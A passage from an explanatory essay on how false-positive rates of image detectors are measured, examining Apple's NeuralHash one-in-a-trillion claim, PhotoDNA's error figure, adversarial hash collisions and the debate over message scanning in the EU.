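# Adversarial false-positive rates and the one-in-a-trillion claim

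## What a false-positive rate measures

In August 2021 Apple announced software that would search photographs uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the likelihood that the system would wrongly identify any given account at "less than one in one trillion per year". Apple later withdrew the plan. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who studied the image-matching code and Microsoft's equivalent in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), report that the code is still on Apple's devices.

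Makers of many other detectors also publish small error rates. These rates usually describe inputs that were not chosen to fool the detector. People disagree about how useful the rates are when someone does choose inputs to fool it. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "likelihood", because chance can enter a detector in more than one place, and the meaning of a small error rate depends on where.

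### Rates per image, per account and per year

A detector is any procedure that takes an input and returns "match" or "no match". A false positive is a match on an input that should not match, and the false-positive rate is the share of such inputs on which the detector returns a match. This rate differs from the share of matches that are false. A scanner with a false-positive rate of one in a million, run over a million innocent photographs and one illegal one, will return about two matches, one of them false.

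Many detectors compute a score, such as how similar two images are, and report a match when the score passes a threshold. Loosening the threshold catches more targets but also more harmless inputs, so a false-positive rate means little unless the threshold is also given. Apple's system had a second threshold, called the match threshold, which was the number of matching images an account had to hold before the system flagged it.

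The unit therefore matters. In the *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) reported 3 false matches in a test on 100 million harmless photographs, then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million per image to be safe. At that rate, a library of 10,000 photographs has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 in 100, of containing at least one false match. Flagging accounts on a single match would produce too many false alerts, and Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an outside expert's assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) uses "false positive rate" for pictures and "false alert rate" for accounts (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). The one in a trillion is a false alert rate, which Apple calculated because no practical test could observe such a rare event.

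The false-positive rate per image also depends on the rate per comparison and the number of comparisons. The software checks each photograph against a list of known images. If two unrelated images match with probability q, the chance that an unrelated photograph matches at least one of L entries is roughly L × q, as long as that product is small. Doubling the list therefore about doubles the rate per image, even if the matching software stays the same.

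The sources also differ on the time period. The FAQ and Apple's technical overview, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), give the one-in-a-trillion figure per year, but the threat model review gives it per account with no time unit. The difference hardly matters at that rate, because a billion accounts would produce an expected 0.001 wrongful flags, whether per year or in total. If the rate were one in a million, the same accounts would produce an expected thousand wrongful flags, and it would matter whether that was per year or in total.

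### Random inputs, a fixed detector

A toy detector helps show where the chance in a false-positive rate lies. Suppose a clerk wants to spot the six-digit code 562417 but, to save effort, checks only the last three digits. The detector D returns a match, D(x) = 1, whenever x ends in 417. Of the million six-digit codes, a thousand end in 417, and 999 of those are wrong. If someone draws a wrong code at random, the clerk mistakes it for 562417 with probability 999/999,999, which is 1 in 1,001.

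In symbols, the rate is

Pr[D(X) = 1], with X drawn from P,

where P is some distribution over inputs that should not match. The detector never changes, and all the chance is in X. Apple's 3 in 100 million is an estimate of this kind, with P being whatever process filled the test set with photographs. When nobody chose the inputs with the detector in mind, the result is the accidental rate.

An accidental false-positive rate depends on both the detector and the distribution of its inputs. A clerk who accepts any code ending in 417 will make no mistakes if every code he sees ends in zero, but will accept every wrong code if they all end in 417. The rates of real detectors also vary with their inputs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the same copy of Apple's matching code over two collections of 202,599 pictures each. They found no two different-looking pictures that the code treated as the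 same among photographs without people, but 12 such cases among celebrity portraits.

An attacker who sends the clerk 100417 all day creates another distribution of inputs, for which the false-positive rate is 1. A test on ordinary codes gives no information about that rate. An adversarial false positive is one that somebody causes on purpose by choosing or altering the input. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues write in *Squint Hard Enough*, a study of attacks on image matching, that engineers measure accuracy by counting false positives on a collection of natural images, and that the rate could be dramatically higher where someone can induce matches.

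### A random detector, an arbitrary input

The clerk could do better by moving the chance inside the detector. Before seeing any codes, the clerk gives each of the million codes a random label between 000 and 999, keeps the table secret, and reports a match whenever a code has the same label as 562417. Write R for the clerk's random choices. For every wrong code x,

Pr[D_R(x) = 1] = 1/1,000, with the probability taken over R.

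The guarantee holds wherever x came from. Even an adversary may choose x, picking the most difficult code they can think of, provided they choose it without learning anything about R. The guarantee also covers every distribution of inputs that is independent of R, because the average of numbers that all equal 1/1,000 is 1/1,000. This kind of error limit is called a worst-case bound. It holds for every possible input because the probability is taken over the detector's own random choices.

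Computer scientists use false-positive rates to describe Bloom filters, which store lists compactly. A Bloom filter keeps a short randomised summary of the list instead of the entries themselves. It accepts every item on the list and occasionally accepts one that isn't. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) defines a filter's error rate as at most ε if, for any fixed item not on the list, the probability of accepting it is at most ε over the random choices made at set-up. A filter for n entries needs at least roughly n log₂(1/ε) bits of memory. For a million email addresses and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about ten million bits, or a little over a megabyte.

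The guarantee assumes that someone fixes the input before the detector makes its draw. After the draw, the clerk's table has about a thousand wrong codes with the fatal label. Which codes these are is secret, but an enemy who can submit codes and see the verdicts will hit one after about a thousand tries and can then use it for as long as the table lasts. Naor and Yogev give the example of a mail system that stores its list of approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer opens new addresses, writes from each to an account of their own, and sees which messages reach the inbox. The spammer may then be able to find many more unapproved addresses that the filter accepts than the number of trials it took. The bound of ε covers each address fixed in advance, but not addresses chosen using earlier answers.

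### Nothing random

Apple designed its system so that every phone would carry the same matching software and the same encrypted list, partly to prevent anyone from targeting one person with a special list. Because the detector is fixed, chance plays no part in whether its output D(x) for a particular photo x is 1 or 0.

It is tempting to ask for the error rate on the worst input anyway. For a fixed detector this is

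max D(x), over all x that should not match,

and it equals 1 as soon as a single false positive exists anywhere. The clerk who reads three digits scores 1. A clerk who reads all six digits but by some slip accepts one wrong code also scores 1, and so does a clerk who accepts everything. A scale on which these three come out equal is no use for comparing detectors.

Cryptographers encountered this problem long ago with hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. They want a function for which nobody can find two files with the same code, even though such pairs must exist. Bellare and Rogaway, in their lecture notes on cryptography, show this for SHA-1, a once-standard function with 160-bit codes. Even among messages of only 256 bits, 2^256 messages must share 2^160 codes, an average of 2^96 messages per code. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing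 Human Ignorance* that because such a pair exists, so does a short, fast program that prints it. The best possible attacker therefore has a success rate of 1 against every hash function. People who call a function secure mean that no human knows how to write that program. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* gives the same interpretation of the claim that SHA-512 is secure.

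Rogaway discusses two ways to deal with this problem. The traditional one is to pretend that the designers picked the function at random from a large family, using a key that they then published. No single program can store a pair for every key, so the attacker's chance of success becomes a meaningful number again. Since the attacker can read the key, the function's security now depends on how hard it is to find a pair. Rogaway objects that nobody picked SHA-1 at random, and prefers to prove results of the form "anyone who breaks this signature scheme can use the following procedure to find a pair". The scheme's security then depends on whether anyone knows how to find a pair, which the theorem does not claim is impossible.

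Evaluations of detectors should therefore measure how hard it is for an attacker to cause a false positive. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker with stated knowledge and effort causes one. The attack cost is the computation, queries or money needed to cause one. Both measures require a description of what the attacker can see. White-box access means knowing the detector's internal workings, and black-box access means seeing only its outputs. An attacker who knows that the clerk reads only three digits needs one try to cause a false positive.

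The accidental rate does set an upper limit on the work an attack requires. If a share p of ordinary inputs match by accident, an attacker who can see the verdicts can feed in ordinary inputs until one matches, which takes about 1/p tries, or some 33 million photographs at a rate of 3 in 100 million. (Apple's design kept the verdicts from users, so the attacker would also need some way around that.) A better method than guessing could take far less work, so a tiny accidental rate is compatible with an attack that takes almost none.

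### How NeuralHash turns a picture into a code

How much better than guessing an attacker can do depends on how the detector works. Apple's detector used a perceptual hash function called NeuralHash, which computes a short code from an image so that images that look alike get equal or close codes. The technical overview shows a colour photograph and a black-and-white version of it with the same code. Slight cropping and resizing are also supposed to leave the code unchanged.

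Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the function from a Mac and give the most detailed public description of its steps in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). The extracted function may not match what Apple would have launched. When a developer extracted a copy from iOS 14.3, Apple said it was not the version for the scanning system, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

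The software first resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and scales each pixel's red, green and blue values to lie between −1 and 1, which gives 388,800 numbers. A neural network with 1.8 million adjustable parameters then reduces these to 128 numbers, which one can think of as an arrow z in a space of 128 dimensions. Apple trained the network on pairs of pictures, pushing their arrows together if one picture was a cropped or rescaled copy of the other, and apart if the pictures were different.

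The last step turns the arrow z into a 96-bit code. A fixed table of 128 by 96 numbers defines 96 planes through the origin of that space, and each bit records which side of one plane the arrow falls on. To compute bit i, the software multiplies z entry by entry with b_i, the list of 128 numbers that defines plane i, and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative.

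Consider an example in two dimensions with three planes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −4). A picture with the arrow (3, 1) has sums of 3, 1 and −1, so its code is 110. Brightening the picture a little might move the arrow to (3.1, 0.9). The sums become 3.1, 0.9 and −0.5, and the code stays 110, as intended. Moving the arrow further, to (3, 0.7), makes the third sum positive and changes the code to 111. An entirely different picture with the arrow (1, 5) has sums of 1, 5 and −19, so its code is also 110, and its match with the first picture is a false positive. All arrows between the same planes share a code, whatever the pictures look like.

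The chance that a randomly oriented plane separates two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Arrows at right angles should differ in about 48 of the 96 bits, and arrows two degrees apart in about one. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance, and a detector can require a distance of zero or accept any distance below a threshold. Accounts differ on which Apple intended. The security blog Educated Guesswork understood the scanning system to require exact matches, and noted that this is a problem because different Apple devices can compute codes a few bits apart for the same picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel interpreted Apple's documents to mean that near matches count too.

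The length of a code determines how many codes are possible, but we can infer little from it about how evenly real pictures spread over them. If every bit of a 96-bit code were an independent coin toss, two unrelated pictures would have about a 1 in 8 × 10^28 chance of sharing a code, and the false-positive rate per picture against a list of a million images would be about 1 in 8 × 10^22. Apple measured a much higher rate of 3 in 10^8.

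Those 3 photographs also show that false positives exist, so NeuralHash's error rate on the worst input is 1. There must be a great many more, because with 256 levels for each colour value there are 2^3,110,400 possible pictures at NeuralHash's input size and only 2^96 possible codes.

### Perceptual and cryptographic hashes

SHA-1 also maps a vast number of inputs to far fewer codes, so shared codes alone don't make a detector easy to fool. With a cryptographic hash like SHA-1, changing one bit of a file produces a code with no visible relation to the old one, so someone who wants a particular code can't tell whether a given change brought it nearer. A perceptual hash has to keep similar pictures together, so a small change to the picture makes a small, traceable change to the arrow. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which pixels to change to move the arrow across a chosen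 plane. Prokos and colleagues trace the weakness of perceptual hashes to their most useful feature, their tolerance of small modifications.

Engineers accept this weakness in perceptual hashes because cryptographic hashes are easy to evade. Changing one pixel of a forbidden picture is enough to get it past a list of cryptographic hashes. Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* describes the choice as a trade in which evasion gets harder and faking a match gets easier. The trade looks good as long as the function runs on a company's own servers, where its workings can stay secret, but Apple's design put the function on the user's phone.

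Two terms for engineered matches, "collision" and "second preimage", come from cryptography and need a small adjustment for perceptual hashes. In cryptography, a collision is two different inputs with the same code. A perceptual hash is supposed to give a photograph and its resized copy the same code, so a collision here means two different-looking images whose codes are the same or close enough to count as a match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call a collision natural when nobody modified either image to cause it. A second preimage is an input made to collide with one given target.

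Finding a second preimage by guessing is much harder than finding a collision. Among k images there are about k²/2 pairs, any of which may collide, so with an ideal 96-bit code the first collision should appear after around 2^48 images, or 280 trillion. Matching one given code takes around 2^96 tries, and a list of a million targets reduces that only to about 2^76. An attacker who wants to get an innocent person's account flagged has to match images on the list, because a collision between two images that aren't on it flags nobody. These estimates assume that the attacker is guessing and that the codes behave like random bits.

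## The case for the published figure

Apple's engineers knew that someone could alter a harmless picture until it matched an entry on the list. Apple discusses this attack in its threat model review, which also explains the one-in-a-trillion figure, and relies on later checks to catch such pictures. The figure covers a different risk, that of an innocent person being flagged purely by chance.

Defenders of published error rates think it is reasonable to measure accidental matches separately from forged ones. Most people whose photographs are scanned have no enemy who would forge a match, but chance matches occur whether or not anyone is attacking. If a billion people had 10,000 photographs each, a system that flagged accounts on a single match would flag about ten million of them by accident, at Apple's assumed rate per image. A company has to solve this problem before launch, and the public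 needs a number to judge whether it has. A company that publishes its rate of accidental matches is not claiming that the system can resist forged ones.

The accidental rate also matters for privacy, because Apple's employees would look at pictures from flagged accounts. The lower the rate, the fewer innocent people's photographs they would see. Forsyth makes this point in the assessment Apple published, concluding that Apple would see pictures from harmless users "very seldom, if ever".

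### From photograph to report

Apple built the match threshold into the encryption, so the company could not quietly ignore it. Child safety organisations would supply the codes of known illegal images. Apple would keep only the codes submitted by at least two organisations under different governments, so that no single government could add pictures of its own. The encrypted list would then ship inside the operating system.

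When uploading a photograph to iCloud Photos, a phone would compute the picture's NeuralHash code and compare it with the list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the others. In Apple's version, the phone would be unable to determine whether there was a match. It would put the result, the picture's code and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy, in an encrypted packet called a safety voucher and upload it with the photograph.

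Apple's technical overview explains that a second method, threshold secret sharing, keeps the vouchers closed until an account has enough matches. This method splits a key into pieces so that a set number of pieces rebuilds it and any smaller number reveals nothing. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is compatible with every possible key. A more complicated curve can require 30 points instead of two. If each matching photograph supplies one point, an account with 29 matches gives Apple nothing it can read.

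Phones would also upload dummy vouchers filled with noise, so that Apple's servers could not tell how many matches an account had while it was below the threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, a second perceptual hash and then human reviewers would check the matching pictures. If the reviewers confirmed the pictures were illegal, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects such reports.

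### From three false matches to one in a trillion

Apple's calculation starts from two tests of NeuralHash against a list made from NCMEC's collection. The first, on 100 million photographs, produced 3 false matches. The second, on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, produced none. Apple then assumed a false-match rate of one in a million per image. It calls this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only about 33 times the rate measured in the first test.

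The first test supports the assumption well, at least for photographs like those tested. A true rate of one in a million would have produced about 100 false matches, and the chance of seeing only 3 would be negligible. Even a rate of 9 in 100 million would produce 3 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The second test is much weaker evidence. At one in a million, 500,000 pictures would produce half a false match on average, and none about 61% of the time. At 6 in a million, they would still produce none about 5% of the time.

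In the review, Apple gives these inputs and the resulting threshold but no formula. The standard way to connect them is the Poisson formula, which gives the probability of a certain number of rare events when the events are independent. If a library holds N photographs and each has a chance p of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = N × p, and

Pr[exactly k false matches] = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

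where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. A library of a million photographs at one in a million has λ = 1. It has a 37% chance of containing no false match, a 37% chance of one and an 18% chance of two. The chance of exactly five is 0.3%, and the chance of exactly ten is about 1 in 10 million. The probabilities fall faster and faster because k! grows so quickly.

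To get the chance of wrongly flagging the account, one adds up the probabilities for every k from the threshold upwards. With a threshold of 14 the total is about 1 in 220 billion, which is too high. With a threshold of 15 it is about 1 in 3.3 trillion. Fifteen matches are therefore enough for a library of a million photographs. The same sum gives the smallest threshold that keeps the risk below one in a trillion for other libraries:

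| Photographs in the library | Expected false matches at 1 in a million | Threshold needed at 1 in a million | Threshold needed at the measured 3 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| 5,700,000 | 5.7 | 30 | 9 |

Apple set the threshold for a library larger than the largest real one, but did not say how large. A threshold of 30 meets the one-in-a-trillion target for libraries of up to roughly 5.7 million photographs, and someone who took 100 pictures a day would need more than 150 years to collect that many. If 30 was the smallest threshold that met the target, Apple must have assumed a library of about 5.4 to 5.8 million photographs, but it may have rounded up to 30.

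The one-in-a-trillion figure is thus a limit for the largest accounts, and the risk for ordinary accounts is far smaller. For a library of 10,000 photographs and a threshold of 30, the same formula gives a risk of about 1 in 3 × 10^92. This number is not a literal estimate, because a software bug or a mistake in the list is vastly more likely.

Its size does show how much error in the rate per image the threshold allows for. With 10,000 photographs, the rate per image could rise from one in a million to about 1 in 1,700 before the risk to the account reached one in a trillion. If the true rate for adult pornography were 6 in a million, near the limit of what Apple's second test could rule out, someone with a million such pictures would still face a risk of only about 1 in 400 billion. The best technical argument for Apple's figure is that the company did not need to know the rate per image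 precisely, because with a threshold of 30 even a mediocre detector would almost never flag an account by chance.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation depends on a rate per image that holds for the photographs people keep. Apple left room for that rate to be 33 times higher than in its large test, which researchers have since challenged with tests on ordinary pictures. The same margin has to cover growth in the list. If nothing else raised the rate, the list could become about 33 times longer before the rate reached one in a million.

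If some photographs are more likely to match than others, λ is the sum of their separate probabilities, and the formula still works well as long as each probability is small. But if one person's whole library consists of pictures that are more likely to match, that person's λ is higher than the average rate would give.

The calculation's most important assumption is that false matches are independent, meaning that one false match in a library doesn't make another more likely. The threshold's effectiveness depends almost entirely on this. But people often take several photos of the same scene, and Apple designed NeuralHash to give similar pictures the same code. If one photo of a birthday cake falsely matches an entry on the list, the next nine probably will too.

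Suppose a library of a million photographs consists of 100,000 bursts of ten nearly identical shots. Each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, and if it matches, all ten shots do. The rate per photograph is still one in a million and the expected number of false matches is still 1, but three matching bursts are now enough to reach 30 matches. The expected number of matching bursts is 0.1, so the Poisson formula gives a chance of about 1 in 6,500 that three or more will match. If the photographs were independent, the chance of reaching 30 matches would be about 1 in 7 × 10^32.

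No real library looks like this, and a defender of Apple's figure can point out that an ordinary one is much safer. With 10,000 photographs in bursts of ten, the chance of a wrongful flag is about 1 in 6 billion. That is far higher than one in a trillion, but a billion such accounts would still produce fewer than one wrongful flag on average. Apple also intended to keep measuring the rate after launch, and said it might change the threshold but would never set it lower than the one-in-a-trillion target required.

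The assumption that false matches are independent fails completely when somebody sends the pictures on purpose. Thirty doctored photographs from one sender have a common cause, and an attacker who can make one of them can repeat the method 29 times. The threshold therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 30 at most, even though it makes an accidental flag astronomically less likely.

### PhotoDNA's one in 50 billion

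The other well-known figure in image scanning is for PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. Unlike Apple's system, PhotoDNA has been in use for many years, usually on companies' own servers. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, written testimony to a US House committee, Farid (2019) gave it "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". He also credited PhotoDNA with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received in 2018.

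Farid used the figure to compare PhotoDNA with a system, shown off by Facebook's chief technology officer, that could tell pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana with 91% accuracy. He argued that a system that is wrong about one time in ten cannot moderate a billion uploads a day by itself, and that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude to match PhotoDNA. Facebook's system has to judge pictures it has never seen, while PhotoDNA only looks for copies of particular pictures. An unrelated photograph causes a false match only if it closely resembles one of those pictures in the features the hash measures. Farid's comparison would hold even if PhotoDNA's true error rate were thousands of times higher than 1 in 50 billion.

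The figure is a much weaker measurement than Apple's. Farid's testimony gives no test set, matching distance or method of calculation. It also does not specify whether the rate is per picture or per comparison. If 1 in 50 billion is the rate per picture, Facebook's billion daily uploads would produce one false match every 50 days. If it is the rate per comparison and the list has a million entries, each upload has a million chances to match, and the same traffic would produce about 20,000 false matches a day.

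Farid repeated the figure in an essay for the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights organisation. A 2023 European Commission report on scanning then put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace that sentence to Farid's testimony, which gave an approximate, expected rate rather than a tested maximum. They point out that he did not explain or justify the estimate.

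Tests could support such a figure in principle. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 50 billion requires about 150 billion independent trials without an error. Comparing 400,000 photographs with a list of 400,000 others gives 160 billion pairs, though the pairs are not independent because each photograph appears in 400,000 of them. Microsoft could easily run a test on that scale, but neither the testimony nor the Commission's sentence describes one. Apple's published rate is therefore easier to defend, because outsiders can check the steps and dispute the assumptions.

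### Engineered matches as ordinary false positives

The defence so far covers only accidental false positives. In July 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson extended it to attacks. Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Their paper, which does not represent government policy, discussed scanning on users' own devices. Some governments hoped this would let them find illegal images despite end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company running a messaging service from reading the messages.

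Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, accept that it is relatively simple to make harmless images that trigger a detector, but conclude that such attacks "appear to be equivalent to the generic false positive problem". They reason that because every detector makes some mistakes, its operator must already have a process for handling harmless images that match, and that an engineered match enters the same process as an accidental one.

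Defenders of the figure describe the review process in some detail because they think critics wrongly imagine a match going straight to the police. Usually, a moderator at the company first looks at the picture. If it seems illegal, the company sends it to NCMEC, whose staff make their own judgement. NCMEC then forwards the report to the police of the relevant country, who decide what to do. Someone who sends doctored pictures to an enemy's account would have to get them past people at each stage before the enemy came under investigation.

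Levy and Robinson also ask who would gain from engineering a match. Offenders sometimes send real abuse images to children to win their trust or to persuade them to send pictures of themselves. An offender of this kind wants to influence the child, and gains nothing from a harmless picture that only looks illegal to the software. The paper does recognise the other case, in which someone sends false matches to get a target investigated or tracked, and relies on the independent checks to deal with it. (Someone could also plant real illegal images, in which case the match would be correct.)

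British statistics give some idea of how much sorting happens after detection. In 2021 NCMEC received 29.4 million reports worldwide. The UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC that year and sent 20,038 of them to local police forces. According to Levy and Robinson, some of the 102,842 were incomplete or turned out on investigation not to involve child abuse. This supports their claim that a report does not automatically lead to a police investigation. It also means that NCMEC had passed on some reports of material that wasn't child abuse.

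The argument that adversarial and accidental false positives are equivalent is strongest at the human review stage. A moderator has to decide whether a picture shows child abuse, and the reason the software matched it doesn't affect the answer. If 30 pictures of dogs arrive from one account, the moderator can reject them without knowing whether an attacker caused the matches or they happened by chance. Apple expected its own reviewers to work the same way.

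Engineered matches differ from accidental ones in number and content. A company can use the accidental rate to predict how many harmless pictures its moderators will see, and hire accordingly, but attackers decide how many to send. Levy and Robinson warn that in any system with human moderators, someone could send matching pictures in bulk to overwhelm them. An accidental match may show anything, while an attacker can pick legal pornography that a tired moderator might misjudge.

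The conclusion also depends on review taking place. Levy and Robinson find it strange that a small number of companies send matches to NCMEC without looking at them. They also concede that current perceptual hashes are widely vulnerable to attack and that companies should replace them or add protections, although they knew of no real attack in more than a decade of use. The equivalence claim therefore concerns the outcome of false positives and does not show that attackers will cause few of them.

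Even if human review is good enough to stop engineered matches, Apple still needed a very low accidental rate, because reviewers can work carefully only if they have few pictures to check. Without a threshold, they would have to look through millions of chance matches from people who had done nothing wrong. The threshold removes nearly all of these, so reviewers can concentrate on the accounts that remain, including any that an attacker has targeted. On this view, the published figure shows the public that the automated stage leaves reviewers a manageable amount of work, but it does not measure how well they cope with an attack.

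### Scanning after Apple's withdrawal

Apple never ran the system, so nobody knows how its figure would have held up in use. In August 2021 the company still planned to launch in the United States later that year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*. It withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, and Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, links to a post of 7 December 2022 headed "Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning". In the European Union, scanning remains voluntary. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the member states dropped an explicit duty to scan private messages from their negotiating position in November 2025 and adopted temporary rules in July 2026. These rules let messaging services look for abuse material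 but exempt end-to-end encrypted apps. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have also provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent rules, but the European Parliament wants scanning to target specific users with a judge's approval, while many member states want companies to be free to scan more widely. Lekander (2026), in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*, reported that the round of talks planned for 8 December 2026 ended without agreement. The temporary rules therefore remain in force until 3 April 2028.

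## The objection from ordinary data

Some critics think that figures like Apple's can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the detector. An error rate of one in a trillion is too low to measure directly. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than one account in a trillion per year, a company would have to run it on a billion accounts for 3,000 years without a false positive. Apple instead measured how often single photographs match by accident and calculated the account error rate from that. The critics dispute steps in that calculation, using evidence from ordinary, unaltered pictures.

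### What a clean test rules out

Apple's test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures produced no false matches, but it was too small to support the error rate of one in a million that Apple called its worst case. Under the rule of three, a test on n independent pictures with no errors rules out only error rates above 3/n, at 95% confidence. For Apple's test, that limit is 6 in a million. Apple would have needed three million such pictures without a false match to lower the limit to one in a million.

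The match threshold magnifies this uncertainty. An account reaches the threshold by mistake only if 30 unlikely false matches occur, so for someone with a million pictures, a sixfold increase in the false-match rate per image raises the risk by 21 orders of magnitude. The higher risk is still tiny, and a defender of Apple's design can reasonably consider that sufficient. But because a sixfold uncertainty in the test can change the estimate so much, the estimate isn't a measurement in the usual sense.

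The privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis made a broader complaint in Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, written shortly after Apple published its threat model review. Lewis considered the 100.5 million pictures in Apple's two tests a small sample, and pointed out that WhatsApp users were already uploading an estimated 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. At that rate, it took them about half an hour to upload as many pictures as Apple tested. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an estimate's precision depends on the sample's size and hardly at all on how many photos the scanner will later check.

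Lewis's other points are harder to answer. The rate per photograph depends on the length of the list, which Apple did not give. Apple also did not describe the 100 million photographs, and a function designed to compare all kinds of images may still work better on some than on others. Lewis wrote that a test that outsiders could verify would have answered many of these technical objections, though not the moral objection to scanning people's phones.

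An earlier post, Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples*, shows how an average can hide the people most at risk. Apple had not yet disclosed its threshold, so Lewis assumed a threshold of 10 and an average account that adds 1,278 photographs a year. Working backwards from one in a trillion, Lewis derived a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,858 per photograph. At that rate, a new parent taking 50 photographs a day would have a 6% chance of exceeding the threshold within a year. Apple's later disclosures dealt with this worry, because they showed that Apple had set its threshold for a library larger than any real one. With Apple's threshold of 30, the parent's risk would be about 1 in 90 billion a year, even at Lewis's estimated rate.

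### Photographs that match together

Lewis also raised the problem of burst shots that match together, in a tweet quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of reactions to the extraction of Apple's code. Apple's system removes duplicates, but the shots in a burst are not duplicates, so each could count as a separate match unless Apple had another safeguard.

Suppose an account holds 1,000 bursts of 30 nearly identical frames. Each burst has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, and if it matches, all 30 frames do. One matching burst is then enough to reach Apple's threshold, so the risk to the account is 1,000 × 0.000001, or about one in a thousand. If the same 30,000 photographs matched independently, the risk would be about 1 in 10^78. The rate per photograph is one in a million in both cases, so a company that measures only this rate can't tell which case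 it is in, however many photographs it tests.

Real bursts are probably less dangerous, because NeuralHash is worse at recognising near-copies than the illustration assumes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in their collection of celebrity portraits, but found only 1,559 cases in which NeuralHash gave such pictures exactly the same code, so it missed about 65%. If only ten frames of an unlucky burst matched, three bursts would have to be unlucky, and the risk in the illustration would be about six million times lower. A system that also accepted near matches would catch more of the frames, which would raise the risk again.

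In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) found similar evidence that photographs from one series can have codes close enough to match, but the closest such pair he shows would match only at a looser setting than he recommends. A company could also protect users directly by counting all matches with the same list entry as one match. The objection shows that Apple's figure needed such a protection, or a test on whole photo libraries, but Apple's threat model review explains the figure using only tests on single images.

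### Unrelated pictures with the same code

Outsiders can't repeat Apple's test because the list of codes is secret and the pictures it was made from are illegal. They can instead measure how often two unrelated legal pictures share a code, then multiply that rate by an assumed list length.

Brad Dwyer computed NeuralHash codes for all 1,431,168 pictures in ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train image-recognition software. He reported the results in an August 2021 blog post for Roboflow (2021), the computer-vision company he co-founded. He found 8,272 exact duplicates and 595 other matches. Nearly all of the 595 correctly paired a picture with a resized, cropped or watermarked copy of itself. Only two paired pictures of different things, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm.

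Dwyer gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but this counts every pair twice. There are about 1 trillion distinct pairs, so the rate is about 1 in 500 billion comparisons. That rate would produce the 3 in 100 million that Apple measured if the list had 15,000 entries, and Apple's assumed one in a million if it had 500,000. Dwyer concluded that Apple's measurement was plausible and that NeuralHash worked better than he had expected. With only two collisions, though, the data are compatible with any rate from about 0.24 to 7 in a trillion.

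McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. Ideally, the codes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half of their bits, as random codes would. NeuralHash came close to this ideal, and the distances between its codes followed the expected bell curve fairly well. But the roughly 50 million comparisons could only show how NeuralHash usually behaves. If two unrelated pictures share a code once in 500 billion comparisons, this sample would almost certainly contain no such pair.

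These results reasonably support Apple's defenders when it comes to ordinary photographs. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* also called Apple's procedure "fairly reasonable" in the absence of an attack. Dwyer suspected that NeuralHash would do better on the pictures it was meant for, because both of his colliding pairs had plain backgrounds and looked nothing like what Apple would be searching for.

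### Collisions among faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and tested it on 202,599 celebrity portraits from a public collection called CelebA. They chose faces because both abuse images and people's own photo libraries often contain them. The test needed no knowledge of how NeuralHash works. The researchers computed the pictures' codes, looked for pairs with equal codes, and inspected those pictures by hand. When they weren't sure whether two pictures looked alike, they counted the match as correct.

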